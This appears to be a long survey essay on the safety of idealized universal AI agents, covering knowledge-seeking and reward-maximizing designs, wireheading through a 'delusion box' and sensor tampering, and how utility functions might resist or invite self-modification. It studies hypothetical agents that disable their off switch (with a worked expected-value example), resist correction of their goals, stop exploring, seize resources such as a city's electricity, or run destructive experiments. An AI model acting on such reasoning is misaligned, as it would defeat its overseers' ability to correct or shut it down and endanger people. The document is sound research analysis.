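Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, for certain ways of weighting the future. Leike and Hutter state the result for both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent. It means that the value of the agent's policy, measured by the agent's own goal, converges to the best possible in the true environment. AIXI doesn't have this property because it explores too little to overcome misleading starting weights.

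A different theorem is probably the most directly relevant to self-delusion. Orseau and colleagues proved that the KL agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, including in environments that involve chance. Bayesian agents of this kind eventually learn the value of what they are actually doing, but in general they may never learn what would have happened had they acted differently. In the extreme case, a reward maximizer that stays in the box for good predicts its own observations perfectly but cannot predict what it would see if it switched the box off. If switching off the box is one of the KL agent's possible actions, that agent must eventually be able to predict what lies behind it. This is an inference, since the theorem as stated in the abstract doesn't mention the box. Unlike Statement 4, the theorem covers an agent that has to learn about its world. However,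 it sets no limit on how long the learning takes, and it doesn't rule out the agent going back to the box afterwards.

Convergence alone would be a weak guarantee, because it covers only the futures still possible after the agent's actual history. Orseau pointed out to Muehlhauser that if knowledge-seeking meant learning to predict all possible futures, an agent could succeed by jumping into a trap where it sees the same thing whatever it does, since its predictions would then be perfect. But the knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a jump, and Orseau and colleagues showed that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

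It can do so only for traps it foresees. Suppose an agent expects to learn 20 more bits over its lifetime, and finds a lever that would teach it 1 bit but that it thinks has a 10% chance of trapping it forever. Pulling the lever now would lose it 2 bits of future learning on average, so it leaves the lever alone, at least until it has less left to learn. If it thought the chance was only 1%, the expected loss would be 0.2 bits and it would pull the lever. If the lever then turned out to be a trap, the agent would be stuck, even though it planned correctly given its beliefs.

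Knowledge-seeking is uncomputable, like AIXI, but on the known results it's no harder to compute. Leike and Hutter proved that near-optimal policies for a finite lifetime are limit-computable, as they are for AIXI. This means a program can find one by revising its answer until it eventually settles on a correct one. For exactly optimal policies, their bound is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks uncomputable problems by difficulty. At that level, such a program would also need an oracle to tell it which other programs ever halt. They left open whether this bound could be improved, but expected that it couldn't.

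Leike found that both bounds get one level worse if the agent has an infinite future in which later steps count for less. Total reward can only grow as the planner looks further ahead, so a program can approach it from below. This method doesn't work for entropy because entropy can fall again, for example when the agent becomes nearly certain which deterministic world it is in.

Lattimore proved that BayesExp, the hybrid of reward-seeking and information-seeking, is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, for suitable ways of discounting the future. This means the gap between the value it achieves and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. This guarantee is usually desirable, but in a world with a delusion box, the best possible value comes from using the box, which gives a reward of 1 at every step. If honest work always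 earns less reward than that by at least some fixed amount, BayesExp can meet the guarantee only by spending almost all of its time in the box.

Leike and Hutter don't draw this consequence, but it is easy to derive. It also removes the need to assume that this agent explores enough to find the box. An information-seeking component makes a reward maximizer explore, which makes wireheading more likely. Only agents whose sole goal is knowledge are protected from it.

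### Agents that can surprise themselves

All these results assume unlimited computing power, and Orseau's explanation relies on that assumption too. The claim that the agent "already knows what it would introduce" is true of an agent that can work out the consequences of everything it knows, but a real system can write a short program without being able to predict what it will print.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of a cryptographic random-number generator, a deterministic program that expands a short seed into a long string that looks random to any observer with limited computing time. An ideal agent that knows the seed can calculate the whole string, so the string contains no surprises for that agent. For the limited observer, the program has produced a great deal of new information, although most of it is useless. The paper also notes that the increase in information stays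 small if a short, fast program can undo the transformation, as it can when the box merely swaps two symbols.

A bounded entropy-seeker would therefore be vulnerable even to Ring and Orseau's deterministic box. It could load a generator into the box and get about 1 bit of surprise from every binary digit indefinitely. A bounded information-seeker is safer because, if it treats the digits as coin tosses, it expects to learn nothing from them.

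It has its own problem, however, because a bounded agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as its surroundings. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two answers to a long calculation. Running the calculation in the box then yields 1 bit of information. This knowledge is real, but the agent could keep running new calculations indefinitely without ever looking at the inner environment. The designer could count only information about the environment, which would be enough for an ideal agent. For a bounded agent, this information is hard to separate from information about mathematics, because the agent's hypotheses about the environment are themselves programs whose predictions it can't fully work out.

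Such an agent can also benefit from using the box. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) describes someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. By the standard definition, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone with limited computing power, decryption creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. A bounded agent could load a decryption program into its delusion box and understand the world better than it would from the raw observations. We therefore can't reliably tell whether an agent is deluding itself by checking whether it alters its observations.

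### Where the protection comes from

An engineer might build a knowledge-seeker by having a program calculate and store the information gain after each observation, and making the agent maximize the stored number. That agent would be a reward maximizer again. It may be able to reach the number in memory, and overwriting it would raise it faster than any experiment could. The wireheading tile in Aslanides's maze would work just as well on a stored information gain as on a stored reward.

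Forgetting is a subtler example. Suppose an agent has learned how often the door produces its signal, which removed its 1 bit of uncertainty. It could now erase that memory and learn the same fact again. If the program counts the gains from observations but not the loss from erasure, each round adds another bit to the total, and the agent can repeat this for as long as it runs. An agent that evaluates the plan with its present beliefs expects to learn nothing from a second round of experiments, whatever its future self might record, because it already knows how often the signal appears.

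Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent calculates its own utility, but this does not stop it from using the box, because its utility function depends only on whether certain observations occur, not on how they came about. The knowledge-seeker uses its current weights, which reflect everything it knows about the box and the program it has put there, to judge what a future observation would reveal about the world. It therefore expects to learn nothing from an observation it has forged. The prediction-seeker has the same beliefs, but its goal concerns the observations themselves, so a sequence it has made up serves that goal as well as any other.

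The agent seems to be protected because it judges future histories by its present beliefs about the world behind the observations. This protection covers the agent's own plans, but not changes that something else makes to the agent. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring had studied environments that can read and write an agent's memory, and that it appears difficult in general for an agent to notice such changes. If something else alters the weights, the agent will judge its plans by the altered weights without knowing that anything is wrong.

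Orseau also suggested, though he said he wasn't completely sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking. If the account above is right, this claim is too strong, because an agent that applies a fixed utility function to its current picture of the world should have much the same protection. Hibbard objected that knowledge-seekers have very specialized utility functions. He wanted a protection of this kind that would also keep agents built for other purposes from deluding themselves.

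## What a knowledge-seeking agent would do to the world it studies

A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use a delusion box, but it can still do a lot of damage. It values an experiment only for what it can learn from it. If the experiment destroys something, the agent counts that as a loss only if it could have learned more from what was destroyed.

Suppose an information-seeking agent has ten days left to study a pond. Watching the pond yields half a bit a day. Draining it and dissecting whatever lives there takes one day and yields 8 bits, whenever the agent does it. Once the pond is drained, there is nothing left to watch, so the agent's best plan is to watch for nine days and drain the pond on the tenth, for a total of 12.5 bits. Until the tenth day, it would look like a careful naturalist. The plan would be the same if a village drank from the pond, unless the harm to the village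 changed what the agent could learn.

### Self-preservation

A knowledge-seeker needs to survive, though Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that it is not just a survival agent. They note that it has to prevent the environment from modifying its code, or it can't go on choosing actions intelligently. The environment includes people, who may want to switch the agent off. If the agent expects to learn 40 more bits if left running, and thinks there is a 5% chance that its operators will shut it down before it learns any of them, disabling the off switch is worth 2 bits to it on average. It will disable the switch if doing so means losing less than 2 bits of other learning.

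A knowledge-seeker also takes risks that a pure survival agent would not. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one action deletes the agent's program for a single step and then restores it. A survival agent eventually stops taking that action permanently, so it would never find out if the action became harmless. A knowledge-seeker has a reason to try it again, because the result might have changed.

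### Agents that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a bleak theorem about reward maximizers that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. The theorem covers both strong asymptotic optimality and the weak form, in which only the average shortfall has to shrink to zero.

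Two of the agents it covers borrow their exploration from the KL agent. *BayesExp*, the hybrid with a falling threshold, has the weak guarantee.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces *Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to gain as much information as possible, and at each step it decides at random whether to follow one. It is more likely to follow an expedition that it expects to yield more information, up to a total probability of 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/6 for two-step ones and 1/12 for three-step ones. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it doesn't become ever more farsighted over time.

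A third agent uses *Thompson sampling*. It picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* observes that a closely related method is almost guaranteed to fall into any trap, given enough time.

The theorem generalizes that observation. Let E be any event that could occur in the agent's history. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible. E is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed positive probability of bringing about E within a set number of steps. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the situation has to recur in a lasting share of all steps for E to count as accessible. When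 E is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

The proof starts with an agent that has pulled a lever five times and will never pull it again. A second environment could be identical to the real one, except that a sixth pull would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that pull, so it would have the same experiences in both environments. But in the second one it keeps missing out on the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore pull the lever a sixth time, and by the same reasoning a seventh, and so on forever.

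The same argument applies to any computable plan, however long, that starts from a recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing E, the chance that E still hasn't happened is at most 37% after 100 separate attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the idea.

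The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. A world with a delusion box violates this assumption because the box can supply a reward of 1 at every step. This doesn't make the agents safe, since Cohen and colleagues report that all three agents above try everything even when a heaven exists. BayesExp would presumably spend nearly all its time in the box but still leave occasionally to run another dangerous experiment.

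Cohen and colleagues are concerned with danger to the agent, but E could also be the death of the last tiger or of everyone in a city. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will bring about every such disaster. It sets no deadline, and a disaster can become inaccessible because people have locked the agent out or the agent has already destroyed itself. But people can't rely on the agent to be cautious. As long as the disaster stays within its reach, the agent will keep trying the plan that could cause it, however sure the agent is of the result.

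The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing before some unknown date and 1 at every step afterwards, but there is an even chance at the outset that the date never comes. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Trying again is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the agent never does. It might be giving up a great deal of reward, but Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable given their theorem.

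### Whether the theorem covers a pure knowledge-seeker

A pure knowledge-seeker does not meet the theorem's premises, because it ignores reward. Leike and Hutter state an optimality result for knowledge-seekers, but it concerns the goal of gaining knowledge and covers only deterministic environments. Replacing reward with information in the proof doesn't seem to work either. The proof needs an imaginary environment in which one more pull of the lever yields the maximum reward forever, but an agent that starts with finite uncertainty cannot keep gaining information at a steady rate forever in any environment.

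BayesExp and Inq explore as the KL agent does, but they are doomed under the theorem. Orseau and colleagues showed that the KL agent avoids inescapable traps. The difference seems to be how far ahead each agent looks. The KL agent leaves a risky lever alone because it counts all the future learning it could lose. When Inq plans a one-step expedition, it counts only what it would learn from the next observation, so it will pull the lever if no other action would teach it more in that step.

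The KL agent is cautious only while it has enough left to learn. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that a certain button would permanently end its observations. Pressing the button would settle the remaining doubt, which is worth about 0.011 bits. The agent leaves the button alone as long as it expects to learn more than that from everything else, and presses it once it expects to learn less. It would have no reason to press a button whose effect it already knew for certain, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would keep exploring that option too.

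This caution also applies only to traps that would harm the agent itself. If pressing the button would kill everyone in a nearby town but leave the agent unharmed, the agent's only reason not to press it is what it could still learn from the town.

### From curiosity to control

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that curiosity leads a universal agent to seek power even when power doesn't immediately increase its reward. They measure power by *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the resulting situation. An agent that can press any one of eight buttons has 3 bits of empowerment if each button has a different effect, and none if they all do the same thing.

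Their argument builds on Self-AIXI, a 2023 design that learns to predict its own actions and uses those predictions to estimate the value of its options, instead of searching every possible future. To its objective they add a penalty for the divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. They then derive a relation that amounts to

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence

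As the agent learns, its behaviour approaches the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that AIXI, which the agent comes to resemble, therefore maximizes empowerment.

This last step doesn't follow. Suppose the agent is in the room with eight buttons and the divergence falls from 2 bits to 0. Variational empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3, but only because the gap between it and empowerment itself has closed, and the room still has eight buttons. If none of them worked, the divergence could still fall to 0 and the agent would have no empowerment. Nothing in the derivation gives the agent a reason to look for a room with more buttons.

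The penalty isn't part of the original Self-AIXI either. Hayashi and Takahashi say the original is the case where the penalty's weight is zero. They also treat empowerment as a kind of curiosity, but an agent that knows exactly what each of the eight buttons does has 3 bits of empowerment and nothing to learn from pressing them.

A simpler argument supports much of Hayashi and Takahashi's conclusion. Suppose an agent expects to learn 5 bits with the telescope it has, and 50 bits with one that would use up a city's entire electricity supply. It will want the electricity. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, count control over one's environment among the goals that help with almost any other goal, and it helps with gaining knowledge too. Here the agent wants control as a means, so its incentive depends on how much more it expects to learn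 by having it. This conclusion is weaker than Hayashi and Takahashi's, but it still gives the agent a reason to take the city's electricity.

### Whether people are interesting enough to keep

Elon Musk was much more hopeful when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. He argued that a maximally curious AI would be safe for humanity because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.

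A knowledge-seeking agent would have some reason to preserve humanity. If it wiped people out, it would lose one of the richest subjects it could study, because people keep inventing things that it couldn't have predicted from existing records. A reward maximizer that is indifferent to people has no comparable reason to preserve them.

But this gives the agent a reason to keep people only as something to study. Many mice live and die in laboratories because biologists find them interesting. An agent could learn a lot about people by starting an epidemic or raising children in isolation, and an objective based only on information gain would not penalize either. The agent might also learn nearly as much from a few thousand people as from eight billion, and a smaller population would leave more land and energy for other experiments.

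People would also become less interesting as the agent came to understand them. Whatever remained unpredictable in their behaviour would be noise, which has no value to a KL agent. An entropy-seeker would still value the noise, but it could get noise with fewer resources from an untuned television. So Musk's argument holds only if people remain, indefinitely, a better source of information than any other use of the same resources, and if developers can give an AI system this goal at all.

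Hayashi and Takahashi extend their warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. Their derivation doesn't establish that the warning applies to such a system, but the telescope example gives some reason to worry about one.

### Letting a mentor explore

One way to keep the knowledge without the reckless experiments is to let the agent learn from exploration while someone else chooses the exploratory actions. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an idealized agent of this kind, called BoMAI, which works in separate episodes. Before each episode it calculates how much it would expect to learn if a human mentor took over. It then hands over with probability

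min(1, η · expected information gain)

where η is a constant that the designer sets. With η = 0.1, BoMAI always hands over when it expects to learn 10 bits or more, and does so one time in ten when it expects to learn 1 bit. The gain includes what it would learn about the mentor's habits as well as about the world. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it hands over less and less often, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

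Alongside their theorem about curiosity, Cohen, Catt and Hutter present *Mentee*, which extends the idea to an agent that plans without episodes. They tested it in a 10×10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps in which an agent would lose 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent or the mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into a trap. The comparison was uneven because only Mentee could call on someone who knew where the traps were, but the design is meant to give the agent that kind of help.

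A mentor makes only exploration safer. When Mentee acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still generalize badly and destroy itself. Someone also has to find a mentor who can be trusted to avoid the relevant disasters, including those that harm other people.

Both agents are also reward maximizers, so they bring back the problem that knowledge-seeking was supposed to solve. BoMAI's designers try to contain it with an arrangement that Mentee lacks. They put the computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time BoMAI can affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it was working for.

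Training a model to predict what the mentor would do, and penalizing the agent for straying too far from the prediction, would be easier than asking the mentor but doesn't offer the same protection. The theoretical results in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) imply that if the model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment in fine-tuning a language model gave some evidence that the problem matters in practice.

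### Knowledge without an agent

Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical change, a system that acquires knowledge but doesn't act to get it. Their *Scientist AI* has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain a body of data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. A neural network, called the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. Scientist AI moves back from the knowledge-seeking agent towards Solomonoff induction, which only predicts.

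Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system poses a danger of escaping human control only if it has intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals that persist from one question to the next, and it could only output probabilities.

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent ends up in the delusion box because it chooses actions that make its observations easy to predict. This is less of a reason to distrust a Scientist AI, because training changes only the system's internal parameters, to fit a fixed set of data that it can't alter. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

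Answers can also affect the world without anyone intending it. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail. If the system answers "almost certainly", depositors may panic and cause the bank to fail. If it answers "almost certainly not", the bank may survive. Either forecast could be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or its answers have no effect. The question should then have a single right answer, though perhaps a less useful one to a depositor in the real world, where the forecast has been published.

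Scientist AI is a research plan, and much of its safety depends on how well engineers can carry it out. The training objective has a unique correct solution, but a real network will only approximate it. Researchers have used the proposed methods to generate only short theories in narrow domains, with much smaller networks than those in leading AI systems. Bengio and colleagues say that no one has yet shown how the methods would scale.

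A user could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding in the results. The goal could be knowledge. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system's probabilities to design experiments. If a laboratory always asked the system which experiment had the highest expected information gain and then ran it, the two together would behave like a KL agent.

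A scientist, however, can read the proposal to drain the pond and reject it. Bengio and colleagues would add an automatic check, in which the system estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Someone would still have to specify what counts as harm, because it can't be defined in terms of information gain.

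## Agents that maximize a fixed utility function

A designer who can describe what should happen in the world could give the agent that description as its objective, instead of sending it a reward. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) first argues against reinforcement learning, then proposes an agent that works this way.

*Learning What to Value* is motivated by I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which very intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fare afterward would depend on the machines' goals. Dewey argues that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People don't share that goal, so these agents' actions will often conflict with human goals.

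Suppose a museum has a robot that locks up at night, and a sensor on the back door sends it a reward of 1 when the door is locked. The robot can get the reward by locking the door or by holding a magnet against the sensor. The museum can cover the sensor, but the cover is then an obstacle between the robot and the reward, and a more capable robot will be better at getting around it.

Dewey's alternative changes one term in the decision rule. Let H be a complete history of the agent's life, from its first action to its last observation. For each action a that is open to it now, a reward maximizer calculates

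Σ ξ(H | h, a) · [ sum of the rewards in H ]

and an observation-utility agent calculates

Σ ξ(H | h, a) · U(H)

Both sums run over every complete history that could follow, assuming the agent acts as well as it can later. U is a rule that the agent itself applies to H. The museum's U might give 1 to any history in which the door stays locked all night and 0 to any other.

A reward maximizer is the special case in which U adds up the rewards, and *Embedded Agency* notes that some researchers consider observation-utility agents a more general kind of reinforcement learner. Changing the formula therefore helps only if U is based on something better than a number from a channel that the agent can tamper with.

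### Judging the future by the present function

Dewey considered three ways such an agent might still cheat. One is to rewrite U so that it always returns the maximum. The robot would not do this, because it chooses its actions using its current U. After the rewrite it would have no further reason to lock the door, and the current U assigns that future a 0.

The robot could also give itself a false memory of having locked the door. But it uses its present U to score the future it expects, and in that future the door stays open. The false memory has no value under that U.

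Sensors are harder to deal with. If the robot uses the magnet, the history will contain exactly the readings that a locked door would have produced, and U is calculated only from the history. Dewey answers that a properly designed U accounts for sensor reliability. Tampering with a sensor leaves evidence in the history, so U will discount the readings that follow, and the robot gains nothing by producing them.

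*Embedded Agency* explains the shift with an example in which a box inside the agent issues rewards based on what is happening. Even if the box is intelligent and punishes attempts to modify it, an agent that tries to maximize the box's output will still try to take control of it. But if the agent uses the box to evaluate the expected outcome of each plan before acting, the box will give a low score to any plan to hack it.

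In the museum, the box might give 1 for a locked door, and the robot might be able to rewire it to give 1,000. A robot that predicts the box's future output values the rewiring at 1,000. A robot that uses the current box to evaluate the plan gives it 0, because the plan leaves the door open. Both robots could have the same hardware, but the first tries to increase the score itself, like a knowledge-seeker built to maximize a stored record of its information gain.

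### Why the goal-seeker still uses the delusion box

Ring and Orseau's paper appeared in the same conference volume as Dewey's and seems to contradict it. Their goal-seeking agent also applies its own utility function to possible futures, but it uses the delusion box.

Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeker's utility from its observations only, whereas Dewey's "observation-utility" function U also depends on the agent's actions. Suppose both functions assign 1 to a history in which the robot turns the key and the sensor reads "locked". If the robot instead gets the same reading by holding a magnet to the sensor, the goal-seeker's function must also assign 1 because the observations are the same, but Dewey's U can assign 0 because the history includes the robot's use of the magnet.

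So the two results are consistent, but Dewey's reply works only if U can detect tampering from the record of actions and observations. This might be fairly easy in the delusion-box world, because each action explicitly includes a program for the box. A real robot's actions are motor movements and messages. U would have to use these to detect that the robot had used a magnet, hung a photograph in front of a camera or paid a guard to report that the door was locked.

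Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that a utility function defined on histories could punish actions that look like wireheading, but the rule against it would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw. Suppose the utility function U correctly gives a 0 to 999 out of 1,000 ways of faking the signal. Actually locking the door works 95% of the time and is worth 0.95, while the one remaining fake always works and is worth 1. The robot will pick that fake because it searches for the plan with the highest score, so U's average accuracy hardly matters.

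Making U stricter can also prevent useful actions. A rule that gave 0 to any history in which the robot touched the sensor would also stop it from replacing a dead battery. And sometimes the history doesn't show whether the door is locked. If a guard may have used a magnet without the robot noticing, the same history is compatible with a locked door and an open one, but U has to give it a single value. The sensible value is the probability that the door is locked, and the agent needs a model of the door, the sensor and the guard to calculate it.

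### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard built this requirement into the design. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its history and then calculate utility from the state of the modelled world. With several hypotheses, the calculation can be written

u(h) = Σ w(ν) · value of the world according to ν, after history h

Suppose the lock often jams, so after turning the key the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the door is locked. The sensor is right 90% of the time. If the robot leaves the sensor alone, the reading is equally likely to be "locked", which raises the probability to 90%, or "unlocked", which lowers it to 10%, so the average is still 50%. If the robot uses the magnet, the sensor will read "locked", but the probability stays at 50% because the robot knows the magnet caused the reading. A model-based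 agent therefore expects the same utility either way. An agent that scores the reading itself would expect a utility of 0.5 without the magnet and 1 with it.

The magnet becomes a disadvantage if the robot can act on what it learns. Suppose it can go back and lock the door with certainty, which lowers its utility by 0.2. With an untampered sensor, it goes back only after reading "unlocked", and its expected utility is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85. With the magnet in place, its best option is to go back every time, which gives 0.8, so the untampered sensor is worth 0.05 to it. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its sensor alone even though, unlike a knowledge-seeker, it values information only as a means of getting the door locked.

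Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, illustrates the idea with his own motives. His model of the world predicts that if he became a methamphetamine addict, he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him. He cares about those things now, so he doesn't take the drug. His motives protect him because they concern people and things in the world, not a feeling of satisfaction, and because he judges the addict's life by his current motives.

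Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever alters the signal on its way to the agent. If utility depends only on the inner state, then

value of a = Σ P(inner state | a) · u(inner state)

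The formula no longer depends on the delusion, so the agent has no incentive to create one. If delusions can affect utility slightly, the incentive is correspondingly small. For example, if a delusion can change the utility of a state by at most 0.01, the agent can gain at most 0.01 by deluding itself.

Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is a utility function defined on the whole state but returning the altered signal. This function depends on the modelled world, as Hibbard requires, yet it gives the highest value to states in which the agent has fixed the signal at its maximum. The designer must therefore be able to distinguish the model's representation of the door from its representation of the sensor. Everitt and Hutter consider this hard when the agent's representation of the world is opaque, and fear it will be too hard in most contexts.

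They tentatively suggest adding up utility over many small pieces of the representation. If the state of the sensors affects only ten pieces out of a million, tampering can change only a tiny share of the total. This might suit a designer who cares about people everywhere equally, but not the museum, where only one door matters.

Mennen approaches the problem from AIXI's formula. Each program in the mixture, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens. Mennen therefore moves utility inside the sum over programs and defines it on the program and the actions:

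Σ w(ν) · U(ν, all the agent's actions)

U can now depend on the door itself, at least according to ν, whether or not the robot ever observes it. Mennen concludes that there is no danger of wireheading. But U must then determine, for any program that could generate the robot's experiences, whether that program contains a locked door. One program might simulate atoms and another might represent the museum as a list of rooms, and neither needs to have a variable called "door". Mennen assumes that U can do this, which is probably the greater part of the problem.

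All these versions also depend on the model being accurate. Hibbard accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler and more serious ways than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

This is a good reply for errors that an agent runs into by accident. But an error that makes a plan look better than it is will attract the agent, as the one undetected fake did. *Embedded Agency* discusses this as *extremal Goodhart*, in which strong optimization pushes an agent into unusual situations where a measure no longer tracks its target. A probability distribution that is accurate about ordinary plans may still be a poor guide to plans chosen from a vast number because they score well under it.

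### Agents that can change their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined the claim that an agent would not rewrite its utility function. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function, or the whole policy, that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. Real agents would have fewer opportunities to modify themselves, so if this agent refrains from a change, they should too.

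Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and they distinguish three ways. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent uses its present function and takes into account that its modified self will choose the moves.

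For example, suppose the agent averages 0.6 per game when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care. It values each game 0.9 times as much as the one before. From the next game on, trying to win is worth a total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, not caring is worth 1, and the highest possible total is 10.

| Agent | Function that scores later games | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" |
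|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. Switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent. After the switch, the agent may act only to survive and keep receiving that score, and it could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it might do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits. A realistic agent makes only harmless changes, because every policy it might adopt later is still optimal under its original utility function.

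The proof for the realistic agent is short. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that, by its present utility function, would act worse than the old one after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting the policy lowers its expected utility now, and an optimal agent won't adopt it. Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of the ignorant agent, which can still choose a different optimal policy and damage itself. The newer theorem covers all the realistic agent's optimal policies, though only for situations that can arise when the agent follows them.

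The theorem also shows that U doesn't have to penalize self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

This confirms Dewey's reply about rewriting U, but not his reply about sensors. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result does not stop the agent from modifying the chess program to report a high reward when the agent isn't winning. In their example, the agent's original utility function is the reward. A realistic agent would refuse to replace that function and could then seize the reward channel to satisfy it. Protecting a goal from change and protecting it from wireheading are separate tasks, and a design can do one without the other.

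A realistic agent's stability becomes a drawback when its goal is wrong. Suppose the museum staff forgot to account for fire in U, so the robot will keep the door locked during a fire with people inside. If the staff try to correct U, the robot will judge the correction by the present U. The corrected robot would sometimes leave the door open at night, which the present U counts as a loss, so the robot has reason to resist the correction.

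Exploration has a similar weakness. Designers often make an agent occasionally try a random action in case its beliefs are wrong. Such actions usually lower expected utility by the agent's own estimate, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop exploring. They give the same warning about agents whose utility function changes as they learn.

Their model leaves out modifications by anyone other than the agent and assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. An agent that had to discover a command's effects by trying it could still ruin its goal by mistake.

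### Histories that break off

Most of these arguments assume that an agent like AIXI still has a well-defined best policy once a designer replaces its reward with some other utility function U. Wyeth and Hutter were apparently the first to work this out rigorously for a broad class of utility functions on histories. Their result requires U to be continuous, because there may otherwise be no best policy, as in their button example. Mennen had used essentially the same example in 2012 and proposed a fallback. The agent starts by picking a tiny margin and any policy whose expected utility is within that margin of the best achievable, then follows that policy forever.

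Another difficulty is that some hypotheses predict the first part of a history and then stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so the agent can't leave them out. To get expected utilities, a designer therefore has to decide what value to give a history that breaks off.

On the usual interpretation, the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, and U must assign a value to each finite history. For a reward maximizer, that value is the reward it has collected so far. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They instead propose treating it as ignorance. The hypothesis makes no prediction about what comes next, so any continuation is possible. They then calculate expected utility with a *Choquet integral*, which in this case means assuming the worst continuation that U allows.

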